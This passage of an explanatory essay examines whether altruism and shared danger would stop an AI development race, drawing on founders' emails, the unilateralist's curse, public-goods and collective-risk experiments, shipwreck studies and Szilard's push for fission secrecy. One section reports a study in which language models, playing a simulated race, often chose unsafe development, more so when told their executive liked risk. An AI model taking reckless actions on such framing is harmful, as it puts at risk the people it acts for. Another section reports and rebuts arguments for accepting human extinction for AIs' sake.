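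Maresca also has an explanation, which reverses his earlier forecast. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents his newer model, in which the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Blockworks, a financial news company, compared the two papers and described the mechanism as a race to save. Workers who fear losing their wages, and who can't invest in risky assets such as AI companies, put all they can into safe ones, which pushes down the return. People scramble to protect themselves from AI in both models, but interest rates rise sharply in one and fall sharply in the other. We therefore can't tell from the direction of interest rates whether people are scrambling.

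A boom in AI shares would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from fear as easily as from optimism. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance. A lawyer who expects AI to take her job might pay a high price for these shares because they would pay out just when she needed the money.

You also can't tell from share prices what buyers mean to do with the money. An altruist who wants to help as many people as possible after AI arrives should buy the same shares as someone who wants to be richer than their neighbours. Saving rates have the same flaw, since a person who gives away half their income to prevent a catastrophe saves less, and so does a person who spends it on holidays because they expect one.

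## Would altruistic motives be enough to prevent a race?

An altruist who expects AI to transform the world may decide to build it. People who all mean well can still race because they distrust each other, because one of them misjudges the danger, or because each cares mostly about their own side.

### Building it before someone worse does

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is among the court exhibits in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair using the same replacement argument in 2002, when he said that someone else would supply arms if Britain didn't.

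For an altruist, the argument works only if the rival would succeed anyway, would do more harm, and wouldn't hurry in response to a new competitor. Suppose a founder thinks her rival's AI would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster and hers would have a 20% chance. If she enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls from 30% to 25%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and that adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk, entering makes a disaster more likely. Even if nobody hurries, entering reduces the risk only if the rival is more than 80% likely to succeed without her, because she might build a dangerous AI that nobody else would have built.

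Suppose two founders reason this way, and hurrying adds 4 percentage points to the risk. Each expects a 29% risk if both build and a 30% risk if the other builds alone, so both build. If each had trusted the other to stay out, neither would have built and there would have been no risk. They face a trust dilemma even though both want only to prevent a disaster. Each also believes her own company is the safer one, so at least one of them is mistaken.

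The founders of the leading AI companies distrusted each other in this way. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. That January, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had told Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its research away "may increase the risk to the world", in an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Hassabis and also feared one under Musk. In race models, a team that fears its rivals for humanity's sake has the same high enmity as one that hates them, and it neglects safety just as much.

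Governments could make a rival's success less certain, but only if they think they can. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet dismissed a pause with "I don't think it's going to happen". The study attributes this to a belief that AI is inevitable. Legislators who believe this have little reason to try to slow AI down, which helps make the belief true.

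The best defence of the replacement argument is that good intentions don't help anyone unless they change what happens. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) says that every moral theory should give some weight to the difference a person makes. A founder who stays out of the field to avoid doing wrong may leave other people worse off if someone worse takes her place. MacAskill also considers the objections that people have reasons not to do harm themselves and not to betray their own principles, whatever others would do.

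But people are often harder to replace than the argument implies. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is a partial retraction by a careers-advice group that had promoted the idea. It warns that anyone who claims to make little difference needs a much more detailed analysis, and that people who are especially good at a job probably aren't very replaceable. Altman hoped to hire many of the top 50 or so researchers, who would have been very hard to replace. Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) also points out that the chain of replacements doesn't end with the first. If an engineer resigns and her company hires someone from a rival, the rival has a vacancy to fill, and so on. Her resignation may slow the field a little even if it barely affects her own company.

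The argument can also be an excuse. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that researchers now say China would build AI if they didn't, but that they didn't give this reason when OpenAI began. Someone who sincerely thought both racing and losing would be terrible would at least suggest a treaty. Musk said in 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He also gave a more self-interested reason, which was that he would like to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly.

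### One mistake among five careful teams

Suppose that five teams trust each other completely and want only what is best for the world. Each is considering whether to switch on a new system, and will do so only if it judges the system safe. The system is in fact dangerous, and each team has a 10% chance of missing this. With *p* as the chance that one team makes the mistake and *N* as the number of teams, the chance that at least one switches it on is

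1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

The probability is 65% with ten teams and 88% with twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's highest bidder to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once he did.

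In a race, one team's mistake can also change what the others do. Once that team has switched on its system, the other four know that a rival is ahead and may decide they have to catch up.

The 41% figure holds only if the teams make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one is wrong would be only 10%. AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so some of their mistakes are probably shared. But they may also share an optimism that makes each of them more likely to be wrong. If each had a 30% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one is wrong would be 83%. One reason to expect such optimism, given in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that the people who took the danger most seriously didn't start AI companies.

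Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this:

- The teams can share their evidence and reasoning. This may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share.
- Each team can ask what it should believe if it turns out to be the most optimistic. In an example where estimates are typically wrong by about 1 unit, a team should act only if the step looks better than neutral by 0.54 units when two teams could take it, and by 1 unit when four could.
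- The teams can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would reduce the 41% to 10%. A majority vote would reduce it to under 1%.

A vote among the people able to build a technology can be biased toward building it, because those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. The unilateralist's curse can also block a good plan. If a pause needs all five companies to join, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is unnecessary, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses.

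Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle might have done harm in the past. If Daniel Ellsberg had followed it, it seems he would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that loyalty and fear of punishment already prevent too many good acts, and lists people like Harriet Tubman who did good by defying the majority.

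Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters when society has few safeguards to catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will reveal any dangers. Such safeguards are scarce for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong thinks future AI belongs in all three groups. This answers the historical objection fairly well, because if Ellsberg had been wrong, others could have tried to repair the damage.

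### Loyalty to one's own side

People who make sacrifices for others often make them for their own family, company or country. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates how such loyalty might have evolved alongside hostility to outsiders. The model has 20 groups of 26 foragers. Each forager is either altruistic or selfish, and either hostile to other groups or tolerant of them. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile fight, and 14% of them die in each war. Either trait alone tends to die out because it leaves people with fewer children. The two can spread together because groups with more fighters win wars and settle the losers' land.

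The simulated population spends most of its time in either a warlike condition with many altruists or a peaceful one with few. In the warlike condition, about two-thirds of people are altruistic fighters and three-quarters of the meetings between groups are hostile. In the peaceful condition, most people are tolerant but selfish, only 4% are altruistic fighters, and 24% of meetings are hostile.

Choi and Bowles had no evidence that genes for these traits exist, and they stress that upbringing and teaching can override hostility to outsiders. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) report in *Parochial Altruism* that the evidence for their assumptions about ancient warfare is mixed. One study they review found that generally more generous people were no more inclined to favour their own group. Kindness and hostility may therefore be easier to separate than the simulation suggests.

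Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed an experiment to separate the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. In an ordinary conflict game, players can keep their money or put it into a pool that helps their own group and harms another. Contributions to this pool were about 30%. When the researchers added a pool that helped the player's group just as much without harming anyone, contributions to the harmful pool fell to about 6%. Most of the apparent aggression had come from people who wanted to help their own group and had no other way to do it.

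The researchers had made up those players' groups, so the players had no reason to dislike each other. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) repeated the experiment with 395 fans of rival German football clubs. Each fan could keep €40 or contribute it, and the researchers paid six of them, chosen at random, according to their choices. Although the fans could help their own side without harming the other, 23% chose the pool that harmed it, and a bitter rivalry made no difference to that share. In a second study, of 1,550 students who supported political parties, only about half of those who contributed chose to harm supporters of the far-right NPD.

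These results suggest that loyal people race mainly when they see no other way to protect their own side. An agreement that keeps both countries safe would give them another way. However, the experiments involved small sums of money, and none of the players had to fear what the other side would do if it won.

Loyalty to one's own country does little to change the decision whether to race. A president who cares about every citizen multiplies both the gains from winning and the losses from a disaster by millions, so the balance between them stays the same. Caring about foreigners too does change that balance. Suppose winning is worth 10 to the winner and −9 to the loser, a disaster is worth −10 to each, and the rival has stopped. A leader loyal only to their own country would keep racing at any risk of disaster below 50%, while one who cared equally about both countries would stop once the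 risk reached about 5%.

### Caring about the AIs themselves

Impartial concern can also favour building AI if it extends to the AIs themselves. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) criticizes utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness, whoever feels it, because they might accept a risk of human extinction to create AIs if AIs could be far happier and more numerous than people. The essay also criticizes accelerationists, who see more intelligent beings as humanity's rightful heirs. The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive.

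One researcher's estimates are weak evidence, and much of the essay's other evidence consists of personal ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction. It also says that members of the movement lead AI safety work at OpenAI and DeepMind, which would be surprising if they didn't mind AI killing everyone.

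Some people openly defend the idea. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of modern AI, has called it "kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last forever. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious. AI Frontiers describes their compromise, in which happy AIs get 99.99% of all resources and people keep 0.01%, but objects that nobody could control AI well enough to guarantee people their share.

The best reply is that AIs' happiness matters but isn't a reason to hurry. If Anyone Builds It agrees with Sutton that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, but argues that a race would probably be catastrophic even for someone with no preference for humans, because greater intelligence doesn't bring greater goodness. Such a person would also lose very little by waiting. If the future could last a billion years, a century's delay loses only a ten-millionth of it, so even a tiny improvement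 in the chance of a good outcome would justify the delay. The reply doesn't help if the alternative to racing is a permanent ban. AI Frontiers warns of that case, in which voters decide to keep humans in charge and utilitarians release the AIs anyway.

### Sharing information, credit and victory

Altruism makes people more willing to tell rivals about dangers. A selfish team might hide a warning that would delay its own launch, while an altruistic one would want everyone to hear it. Sharing estimates can make a harmful step much less likely. Suppose five teams are each deciding whether to take a step that would do 1 unit of harm, and their estimates of its effect are typically wrong by about 1 unit. If each team acts on its own estimate, there is a 58% chance that at least one takes the step. If they all act on the average of their estimates, the chance is about 1%.

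Altruists may still have good reasons for secrecy. Sutskever wrote in 2016 that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group could use what it published. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping its methods secret for this reason or for commercial ones, but they can check whether it still publishes warnings.

People who don't mind sharing credit can also merge their projects, which leaves fewer rivals to race against. Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their shares and personal control to keep working with Musk. In the same email, they admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had been driving their decisions, so their motives were mixed.

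Accepting a rival's success is probably harder. An altruist who thought a rival was just as careful and well-meaning would have no reason to cut corners to beat it, and might even help it. Weisel and Böhm tested something similar in another version of their game, where players could help only their own group or, at no extra cost, help the other group as well. 60% of fans facing their club's bitterest rivals helped only their own side, as did 85% of students who contributed when facing NPD supporters. Many people who wouldn't harm a rival were still unwilling to let it gain, especially when they thought it was morally wrong. Musk's 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was a moral objection of this kind.

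## How do people behave in experiments and disasters with a shared danger?

The football fans and students in those experiments faced no common danger. Other researchers have designed games in which everyone in a group loses if the group does too little, which is closer to the position of rivals building a technology that could kill them all. If shared danger makes people more cooperative, the effect should appear in these games, and in shipwrecks and other disasters where people stand to lose more than money.

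### Paying to avoid a loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with 180 students in groups of six. Each student received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a group fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the students had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had kept.

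Reaching the target cost each student €20 on average. The table compares what a student could expect to take home if everyone paid €20 and if nobody paid. It also gives the results for the ten groups at each level of risk.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 | Average fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 | €118 |
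| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 | €73 |

The students paid more when the danger was greater, as self-interested people would, but self-interest doesn't explain the amounts well. At a 10% risk, a selfish group would pay nothing, yet these students gave up about €12 each and still missed the target. At 90%, everyone would have been five times better off if their group had succeeded, yet half the groups fell just short. At that level of risk, paying is worthwhile only for a student who expects the others to pay enough, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

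*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* later repeated the 90% game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and found that poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones. In another version, described in the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, groups that gave enough to a climate fund earned a bonus of €45 per person. Most groups gave enough when they would get the bonus the next day, fewer did when they had to wait several weeks, and none did when the bonus would pay for planting trees, which would mainly benefit future generations.

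*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This communication did not influence genuine free riders, who keep their money whatever the others do.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players make proposals and pledges before they paid. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. Each member lost €15 unless the group bought 150 chips.

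If everyone buys 15 chips, each student pays €6 and gets back €7.50. A student who buys none while the other nine buy their 15 saves €6 but causes the €15 loss, so a student who trusts the others has no reason to cheat.

Now suppose the number of chips needed is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. Each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Every chip also earns each member €0.05, so it is worth €0.20 to the student who buys it and €2 to the group. Once the cheap chips have run out, a chip costs €1, so buying one loses the student money even though the group gains. The trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is just as bad as before.

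| What the students didn't know | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who bought fewer chips than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 | 2% |
| The number of chips needed | 77 | 0 of 10 | 82% |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 | 75% |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known target, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. Students who didn't know the target proposed that the group buy more chips than the others did, about 167 instead of 150, but then bought about half as many. Most students disliked risk, but how much they disliked it made no visible difference to what they did.

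Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, real AI developers don't know where the safety threshold lies. If Barrett and Dannenberg's result carries over, evidence that AI could kill everyone will increase cooperation less than a precise warning of when it would become able to. The warning might have to be very precise, because with the payoffs in their game, the range of uncertainty would have to shrink from 100 chips to fewer than 16 before a selfish student had a reason to buy the last expensive chip.

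### A selfish minority

Everyone who paid in these games was also protecting their own money. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would protect strangers who could never repay them. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

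A selfish person would take all 20 units. Instead, 68% of people took 10 or fewer, giving up at least half of what they could have had. This is altruism in the strict sense, because the next group had no way to reward them. It rarely saved the pool, however. Only 4 of the 18 groups that had successors left them anything, and no pool lasted until the fourth group. If 68% of people are restrained, the chance that five people chosen at random all are is only

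0.68^5 = 15%

The five careful teams deciding whether to switch on a dangerous system had the same problem, since one exception among them was enough.

Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take, and everyone had to take the median amount. Saving the pool now required only three restrained people instead of all five. The share of people who showed restraint also rose to 88%, probably because they no longer had to fear that someone else would empty the pool. All 20 pools survived to the end of the game. Selfish voters would have chosen to empty the pool, so the vote worked only because most people weren't selfish.

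The vote also had to bind everyone. When it bound only three of the five people, the pools usually ran out. In simulations based on the players' actual decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five people, compared with 1.5% when it bound three. A slowdown that only some of the leading AI developers joined could fail in the same way.

Many people's generosity depends on what they expect from others. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, or 0.4 to each of the four if it went into a common pool. Giving a token therefore left the giver 0.6 worse off but raised the group's total by 0.6. Each student listed how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others.

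Half the students in the experiment gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what others did. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, but the students who matched others' contributions behaved as people do in a trust dilemma. If a third of decision-makers are free riders, a group of two has a 44% chance of containing none, and a group of five has a 13% chance. Nobody has shown that the same proportions hold among the heads of AI companies, but the result is another reason to expect more trouble as the number of rivals grows.

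Cooperation can also fade without any free riders. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that contributions fall over time mainly because many people want to give slightly less than others do. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall by almost 90% in ten rounds.

### A race with a prize

Unlike these games, the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) has a prize for getting ahead. The 340 people who completed the study were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each played one of two companies racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both companies chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved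 them 1.5 steps and earned more money in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

The company that was ahead at the end won £2, and tied companies shared it. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A winner who played unsafe in half the rounds of the 90% version therefore had a 45% chance of losing everything.

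The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The last column shows how often people chose the unsafe option after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 | 56% |
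| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 | 56% |

One unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival and adds little risk, so the temptation is strong even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both players give in every time, they lose most of what they could have had.

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference to how often people played unsafe. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. They added the 10% version later, and people played unsafe somewhat more often in it. Before the race, each player chose among gambles of varying riskiness, but this choice didn't predict who would play unsafe.

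The rival's last move mattered much more. After a rival played unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same more than doubled, in a model that controlled for the player's own last move and position. This resembles the tit-for-tat behaviour common in repeated games, and it means one reckless round can set off others. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove cause and effect.

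The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, a player was more likely to play unsafe the further behind they were, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

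The winner of this race also bears all of the risk. Losing players keep their small earnings even if the winner has an accident. The experiment shows that people will risk their own money to win, but not whether they would risk everyone's lives.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

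The models also responded very differently to the maximum risk. These are the shares of unsafe choices for people and five of the models. The human figures exclude the first round.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
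| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Two players who could make an agreement would choose the same way, because with these payoffs two players who both play unsafe earn slightly more than two who both play safe at 10% and far less at 90%. People's choices were far from this pattern. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average. However, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did, and Pham and colleagues found that it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's next move.

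Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. The human players' own taste for risk had no measurable effect.

The models probably did not all understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could also change its choices, even though the game was the same. The results are a better guide to how AI agents might behave if companies let them make such decisions than to how people would behave.

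### A world about to end

In most of these experiments, people could prevent the disaster. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studied what people do when they can't. ArcheAge is an online game in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses. Its South Korean maker ran a trial version for 11 weeks from December 2011, and everyone knew the company would delete all characters and their property at the end. The study used 275 million records of what 81,174 players did.

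Order didn't collapse in ArcheAge as the trial neared its end. Murders, meaning killings of characters of one's own race, did become more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the trial. But only 334 players, 0.4% of everyone who had taken part, committed one in the final two weeks, although the share among those still playing must have been higher. Some of the 334 had been killing throughout, while others became much more violent near the end.

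Most players gave up self-improvement, which had lost its point, but went on treating each other much as before. On the last day, they completed fewer quests and did less to make their characters stronger. They sent more messages, formed more parties and exchanged more items, and the mood of their public chat stayed slightly positive. Their loss of interest in long-term projects fits the evidence that people who feared nuclear war saved less.

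Players who quit before the end were more likely to commit murder on their last day than those who stayed. Kang and colleagues suggest that quitters had lost their attachment to the game. The players who remained had chosen to stay and probably liked each other's company. They lost only a character, many had been through earlier trials, and they could expect to play again. A player who behaved badly could also meet the same people in the next version.

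### Shipwrecks and other disasters

Shipwrecks put people in real danger of death, and passenger lists record who survived. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of Natural Survival Instincts and Internalized Social Norms*, compared the Titanic and the Lusitania. The Titanic took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912, and about three-quarters of the women on board survived, compared with about a fifth of the men. The Lusitania sank in 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915. Women had no such advantage there, and people aged 16 to 35 were the most likely to survive.

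Frey and colleagues compared the sinkings of the Titanic and the Lusitania and concluded that people act on selfish instincts when they have no time to think, and that social norms return when they have more time. That would be encouraging for a danger that gives years of warning. But the ships differed in more than how long they took to sink. The Lusitania tilted so badly that the crew couldn't launch most of its lifeboats, which would favour young, strong people even if everyone behaved nobly.

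Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters*, found that the Titanic was an exception among 18 shipwrecks involving more than 15,000 people. On average, 61% of crew members survived, compared with 44% of captains, 37% of male passengers, 27% of women and 15% of children. Women did no better on ships that sank slowly, which counts against explaining the Titanic by how slowly it sank. They did better when the captain ordered the crew to save women and children first. On the Titanic, the captain gave that order and officers enforced it.

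Elinder and Erixson described the behaviour they found as "every man for himself". Survival rates can't quite establish that, because crews had the advantage of knowing their ships and men were more often able to swim. But the importance of the captain's order agrees with the voting experiment, in which goodwill was not enough without a rule that bound everyone.

Research on disasters on land finds people behaving much better. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), argued that panic is rare and requires special conditions, above all a belief that the way out is closing. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for Themselves?*, interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including fires, bombings and crowd crushes. Many described strangers helping each other, and those who had come to feel part of one group described more of it. The survivors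 were a small number of volunteers, who may prefer to recall kindness. Still, sociologists have reported the same pattern after many disasters, including Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when early stories of mass violence proved greatly exaggerated.

People may behave differently on sinking ships and in cities after disasters less because of their character than because of whether they have to compete for safety. Taking the last seat in a lifeboat may condemn someone else, whereas a person who digs out a neighbour after an earthquake usually gives up only time and effort. People who think that the winner of an AI race will be safe and everyone else will be at the winner's mercy are like passengers competing for a seat. If they think an accident would kill the winner too, they have no reason to expect that winning would protect them from it.

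### Bigger stakes and a reason to cause the danger

Most players in these experiments stood to lose less than €50, so it matters whether people become more selfish when the sums are larger. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money with a stranger. In an ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Larger sums hardly changed the share people offered in ultimatum games and slightly reduced it in dictator games. *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* attaches more importance to the size of the sum, but also finds that sharing is common.

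These studies show little sign that higher stakes make people more generous, and they provide little evidence about very large sums. The engineer would forfeit $2 million in shares by resigning, roughly 50,000 times what Milinski's students had to lose, and a small decline in generosity could become a large one over that range. Raising the stakes in a dictator game also increases only the money, whereas a transformative technology raises both what people can gain for themselves and the harm they can do to others.

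Students and online volunteers may also be a poor guide to how the people who run AI companies or governments would behave. Someone who has fought for years to lead a company is probably more competitive than the students in the Magdeburg experiment, and in Hauser's experiment a minority of participants was enough to exhaust the shared pools. But leaders also have reputations to protect, advisers to consult and years to bargain with each other, while the volunteers in the race experiment were anonymous and met their rival only once.

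Disasters involve real danger, but the danger is usually obvious and arrives within minutes or days. Passengers on a sinking ship, for example, agree that it is sinking. People disagree about whether AI will cause a disaster at all, and the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments failed even though they had much less to disagree about.

Earthquake victims and ship's passengers gain nothing from the disaster, while a company can profit from building a dangerous technology. Milinski's game and Barrett and Dannenberg's offer no prize to the most reckless player, and the race experiment has no shared disaster. A game with both, plus a threshold nobody knew and bystanders who could also lose their money, would be a much closer test of that situation and would cost little more to run.

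## What did the people who foresaw nuclear weapons do?

The physicists who foresaw nuclear weapons faced both a prize for going first and a danger to everyone, a combination those experiments left out. Their letters and cables show what they feared, and often what they gave up because of it. But this is only one case, and a single large shock could have changed how it ended. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) therefore recommends learning more from the decisions people made along the way than from the outcome.

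### Szilard and the secret of fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after he fled Nazi persecution and came to England. If one neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more, those two could act on other nuclei, and the reactions would multiply until they gave off enormous energy. Szilard applied for a patent in June 1934. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the British authorities kept the patent unpublished until 1949 at Szilard's request.

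Szilard wanted the patent to control how others used the idea, but British physicists suspected him of wanting money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other, but the proposal failed. In December 1938 he gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission, and cancelled the request.

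By then Szilard was in New York without a job. He had resigned from Oxford because he expected war, and he borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon that fission releases neutrons. Szilard wrote in his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted to hide this from Germany, which might otherwise build a bomb first and use it in the coming war. He never proposed stopping the research, and he wanted to do the experiments as fast as he could while keeping the results from the Germans.

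Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was a refugee from fascism like Leo Szilard, but his first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume the worst. The two men had the same evidence and the same enemy, so their disagreement is little evidence of how much either of them cared.

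Fermi nevertheless agreed to hold back Columbia's results when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends asked laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark to do the same. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Physicists therefore had much less to lose by holding back their results. Leading British physicists agreed to help, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

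The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. His group in Paris had already published the first evidence that fission releases neutrons, and on 7 April it sent off a paper estimating that each fission released three or four. His colleagues later recalled that he refused partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists and thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They recalled that the group also feared rivals would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money, and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing.

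A newspaper agency had also wrongly reported that an American group had already made the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. The refusal therefore came from a mixture of principle, rivalry and error. The French paper appeared on 22 April and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

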